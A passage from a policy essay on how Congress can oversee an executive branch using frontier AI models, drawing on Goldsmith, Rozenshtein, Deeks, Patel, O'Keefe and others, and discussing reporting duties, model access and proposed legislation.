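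Goldsmith extends the point to civil servants. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and presidents since Jefferson have tried to make the bureaucracy carry out their policies. If an AI system obeys both the law and the president, Goldsmith sees no reason to call it dictatorship. On this view, an official who delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it is thwarting the voters, and AI would correct a fault in the system.

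Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine the same power in the hands of a president they fear. He also thinks a balance between the president, Congress and permanent officials may express the public's will better than one person's wishes do. Without that balance, government policy could swing violently after every election.

Goldsmith's argument is convincing about deliberate delay of lawful policies, which does voters some harm and is hard to defend as a constitutional check. It is less convincing about illegal orders, because it assumes the AI obeys the law, and neither he nor Rozenshtein knows how to guarantee that. It also relies on elections to keep the president accountable, but voters can punish a president only for what they find out, and in 1971 and 2013 they found out from people who worked for the government.

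## Would the checks built for earlier secrets work on frontier AI?

Leaks matter most when official oversight has failed. After the scandals of the 1970s, Congress tried to rely less on leaks. It set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, and it required presidents to report secret operations. It already controlled funding, and declassification eventually exposed some old secrets. These checks suit a program with a name, a budget and a limited purpose, such as a fleet of satellites, better than they suit a model that thousands of officials use for all kinds of work.

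### Testing the old checks

Dulles could choose which members of Congress to tell about the U-2. Duties to inform Congress later took away much of that discretion. A president must now approve any covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Ashley Deeks lists other reporting duties in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, including those for offensive cyber operations, military action and foreign intelligence surveillance.

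Most of these duties are triggered by something officials can easily recognize, such as an operation. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that an AI system may run in the background all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its decisions must be reported. If an agency reported every use of a general-purpose model, a committee would receive too many reports to read. If it reported only that it had the model, the committee wouldn't learn how the agency used it. Congress could instead strengthen the existing check by requiring a report whenever an agency starts using a model for a listed purpose, such as choosing whom to watch or responding to an investigation.

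A report to Congress can still come too late for it to intervene. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign AI system probes the controls of the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American system has disrupted the other country's military networks. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later that day, when CNN breaks the story. Congress could not stop such an attack, just as it could not stop a nuclear launch, but it could decide in advance which attacks a system may carry out without human approval.

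The standing committees gave some members cleared staff and a lasting reason to learn about secret programs. They can question officials about a model too. But committees mostly divide their work by agency, while one model might serve the CIA, the asylum office and the White House's lawyers at once. Congress also may not know whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so, as Patel explains, it may not know which incidents to investigate. A committee with wider jurisdiction could address the first problem, and a rule requiring agencies to label such reports could address the second.

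The surveillance court was a response to programs like SHAMROCK, which had run for decades without warrants. Deeks expects the court to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates when the government applies to monitor someone. Patel is less sure, but says Congress could require the government to provide this information. Under a separate program, Section 702, the government monitors foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The government targeted nearly 300,000 people under the program in 2024. The court periodically reviews the program's general rules, and Patel thinks it could examine the use of AI during those reviews.

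A court would see only a small part of what a general-purpose model does, even if it asked the right questions. No judge has to approve a White House request to a model for a campaign strategy or a legal argument against a subpoena. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that searches for crimes by combining purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, all of which the government obtained lawfully. A president could have the system scrutinize his opponents and ignore his allies, and a rule about how the government collects information would not prevent that.

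Congress's power over money forced agencies to explain expensive secrets to at least a few members. But access to a company's model costs much less than a satellite program, and even the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was small enough to overlook in a defense budget. A president who wanted to build his own frontier model would need billions of dollars and would probably have to ask Congress. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular use of AI, but it can't enforce the ban unless it finds out about the use.

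Declassification corrects the record and may deter officials who expect to be found out. But it has often taken decades, as with CORONA's pictures and the senators' names on the NSA's watch list. Congress has sped up part of the process by requiring the government to review the surveillance court's most important opinions for release. Delay is a bigger problem with AI, because even three years later a committee might be studying a model that is no longer used.

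AI could also make later investigations easier by reducing their reliance on officials' memories. If agencies had to keep every version of a model and its instructions, an investigator could give the model the same task again to see what advice it probably produced.

These checks mostly need clearer reporting rules, wider jurisdiction and better records to show what the executive does with a model, so in this respect frontier AI differs from earlier secrets in degree. But they were all meant to inform or restrain, not to give Congress the same abilities as the executive.

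### Being briefed and being able to use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). At the time, the president's budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos.

Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, recalled in a committee press release that the presenters at the live demonstration in May told Mythos to find a weakness in a bank and empty its accounts, and it did. Mythos could also repair the weakness. Members learned a lot about the danger, but not whether Mythos could find a mistake in the president's budget or a contradiction in a witness's testimony.

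The central argument for a difference in kind is that a senator who sees a demonstration of a model learns that it could help with her work, but still has to do that work without it. Seeing a satellite photograph, by contrast, tells her what it shows, and she has no use for the camera in her own work.

One reply is that overseers need facts and legal power, not the same tools as the executive. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy influenced how the military guarded nuclear weapons without owning any. The Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK with documents and testimony. If a committee suspects that an agency used a model to spy on a senator, it needs the agency's records and witnesses under oath, because a copy of the model would not show who had used the original.

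The reply is weaker when the committee can discover the facts only by using the model. Suppose an agency claims that its model never helps with an illegal order, but it does so once in every 500 attempts. A demonstration with 20 attempts would have about a 4 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a test with 1,500 would have about a 95 percent chance. Members could have someone else run the test, but that person would need to be independent of the executive and to test the version the agency actually uses.

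A committee might also need AI to read the records. If 5,000 officials each made 20 requests a day, they would produce 100,000 records daily. Ten committee staff who each read 200 a day would see only 2 percent of them. The staff could use a model to pick out suspicious requests. A good public model might be enough, so they may not need the executive's best one.

The reply is weakest when Congress competes with the executive, for example by preparing its own budget estimate or answering thousands of legal claims before a deadline, because legal power alone can't complete these tasks. A committee can use a public model and lose little if the executive's model is only a few months ahead. But if the lead is years, no briefing can make up for it, and Congress can do its job properly only with a comparable model. That would be a difference in kind, though only where the work depends on the model's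 quality and the lead lasts.

### What Deeks means by a double black box

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wants overseers to know whether a secret operation was legal, whether it was carried out competently, and whether someone was responsible for it. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her 2025 book, explains how AI makes all three harder to establish.

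| What overseers want to know | Problem caused by secrecy | Problem added by AI's opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Was it legal? | Few cases reach a court, so much depends on the government's own lawyers | Lawyers may not know what the system took into account or where its training data came from |
| Was it competent? | Few people review a plan, and officials can hide mistakes | Officials may not know whether the system suits the task |
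| Who was responsible? | Outsiders may not know which agency acted | An error could come from the developer, a contractor or the people using the system |

Secrecy alone has done a lot of damage. In 1964 the White House reported that two American destroyers had been attacked. The attack had not happened, but Congress then gave President Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have given him less authority if more members had known the truth. Officials could have prevented this failure by telling them.

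Even officials who are open with Congress cannot explain a system they do not understand. A fully cleared senator cannot learn why a model picked a particular target if the people giving the briefing do not know. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a group of experts that Congress created, interviewed officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Deeks expects power to move from agency lawyers to engineers, who make choices with legal consequences but may have no legal training.

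Legislators did not understand earlier secret technologies very well either. Deeks herself writes that Congress has long struggled to understand technically complex programs. Before AI was involved, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and described them incorrectly to the surveillance court. Few senators could have followed how the NSA broke a code or how a photo interpreter recognized a missile site.

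Somebody could explain the methods behind earlier secrets, such as code-breaking and photo interpretation. A code-breaker could show that the decrypted message made sense, and a second interpreter could study the same photograph. Even a model's developer may be unable to explain its answer. People can still check some answers directly, such as a reported software flaw or arithmetic error. The lack of an explanation matters more when the model predicts that someone is dangerous, because that person may never do anything that proves the prediction right or wrong.

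A model can be opaque even to people who have access to it. If Congress had a copy, its staff could test how the model behaves but might still be unable to explain why.

Deeks proposes a law for high-risk uses of AI in national security, based on the rules for covert action. The president would have to approve these uses personally, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026), which reports on a lecture Deeks gave that spring. Deeks thinks people can agree on procedures more easily than on what AI should be allowed to do. If Congress can't pass the whole law, she thinks it should at least require reports. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff and a review of risky systems by several executive agencies.

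Deeks also hopes that allies, state governments and technology companies can restrain the executive, because they know some of its secrets and it needs their help. Patel doubts that companies will do much, since they are pushing for more AI in national security. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to both views, since Anthropic objected in public but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

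Most of Deeks's proposed remedies strengthen existing checks, which fits the view that frontier AI differs from earlier classified technologies in degree rather than in kind. However, she writes about all kinds of national-security AI, including software that analyzes drone video, and does not specifically consider a president who has a much better general-purpose model than Congress has.

### A model can be copied

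If Congress does need the executive's model, it could get access to it more easily than to any earlier secret technology. A second fleet of spy satellites would have cost billions of dollars. A frontier model is also very expensive to develop, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. But the model doesn't have to be trained again for a second user, so Congress would pay only for the computers that run it and for keeping them secure.

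Computing power can still be scarce, which was one of the White House's reported worries about wider access to Mythos. But dozens of organizations already had the model, so giving Congress access would have added only one more. Congress would need more computing power if every congressional office ran agents day and night.

Security is a harder problem. Someone who steals a model's parameters can use all its abilities, whereas a leaked satellite photograph reveals only what the camera saw. Congress would not need to hold the parameters, because its staff could send questions to a copy somewhere else. The operator of that copy might be able to read the questions, as the Treasury could when it ran its revenue model for the tax committee. Congress should not let an agency it is investigating read its questions. A company could run the copy under a strict contract, or Congress could pay more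 to run it in its own secure facility.

### Proposals for sharing access

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable AI among independent parties. Giving copies to the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House would not meet that condition, because all three answer to the president. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should support sharing, because none of them can be sure who will control the best AI later. A president who already has the best AI may find this argument less persuasive.

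O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI system could audit the executive's models for the other branches without revealing secrets. Such an auditor might read an agency's records inside its secure network and tell a committee only how many requests concerned members of Congress. Both sides would have to trust it, and the agency would have to give it complete records. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically, which might help judges stop an agency that acts very fast.

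Legislators could also use AI to write more intricate laws and gain more control over the executive, according to a short item in Lawfare's *Latest in Congress*. They would not need the executive's best model for this, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The executive is a party to many court cases, so a judge should not rely on a model that the Justice Department runs. Rozenshtein suggests training judges and having courts appoint AI experts.

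In June 2026, Garbarino called for early access to support cyber defense, not to help Congress compete with the president. "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems," he said. His committee's press release emphasizes access for federal agencies, which on its own would mostly give the executive more access. But Congress has networks to protect too, and members who disagree about the president can agree on protecting them. If Congress got access for that purpose, a Senate office could also use the model to look for mistakes in a budget, unless the terms ruled it out.

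O'Keefe offers the most detailed plan, loosely based on Senate confirmation. Congress would bar the executive branch from using most AI in sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would have to submit test results, safeguards and a list of authorized users, and both chambers would have to pass a law approving its use. Narrow AI and testing could be exempt. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

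O'Keefe thinks Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for every possible one, as senators can judge a nominee without defining good character. A new Congressional AI Research Office would test proposed systems and give members a secure place to try them. That would bring members much closer to using the systems than a briefing does.

The plan would also help when Congress is deadlocked. A divided Congress may now be unable to stop a bad system, but under O'Keefe's plan the executive could not use the system until Congress agreed. O'Keefe acknowledges that deadlock could block useful systems too. Congress would first have to enact the ban, probably over a veto. O'Keefe's examples also do not include political persuasion or resisting subpoenas, where a president's better model could do Congress the most harm.

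*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that legislators were working on in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. These bills might make AI safer, but they would also let the executive learn about new models earlier. Congress's disadvantage could grow unless it gave itself similar access.

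### Leaks, party politics and who asks the questions

Every additional user could leak something, as Cowen worried, but the risk depends on what users can do with the model. Congress could use a version with its hacking abilities blocked and no access to agencies' classified files. Staff could still use it to draft bills, check figures and prepare questions for witnesses. A small group with clearances could handle work that needs the blocked abilities or the classified files, as the intelligence committees do with other secrets.

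Partisan use is harder to prevent. A member of Congress could ask how voters would react to a tax cut because she was writing a bill, running for reelection, or both. Davidson and colleagues recommend that government AI should not serve partisan interests. The White House would have to follow this rule as strictly as Congress, or the rule would increase the president's advantage.

Congress also can't act as one body when it questions a model. If committee chairs decided what to ask, a president whose party controlled both chambers would have little to fear from their questions. O'Keefe would divide his research office into majority and minority staff, with more money for the majority but protection for the minority. The parties could share a model more easily than a satellite, because a model can answer both at once, while a satellite's camera can look at only one place at a time. However,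 the minority still could not issue a subpoena, even if its analysis were excellent.

Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take over Congress in January 2027. Democratic committee chairs would then have a strong reason to want access to the models that a Republican president's agencies were using, and the party could make that access a condition of the agencies' funding.
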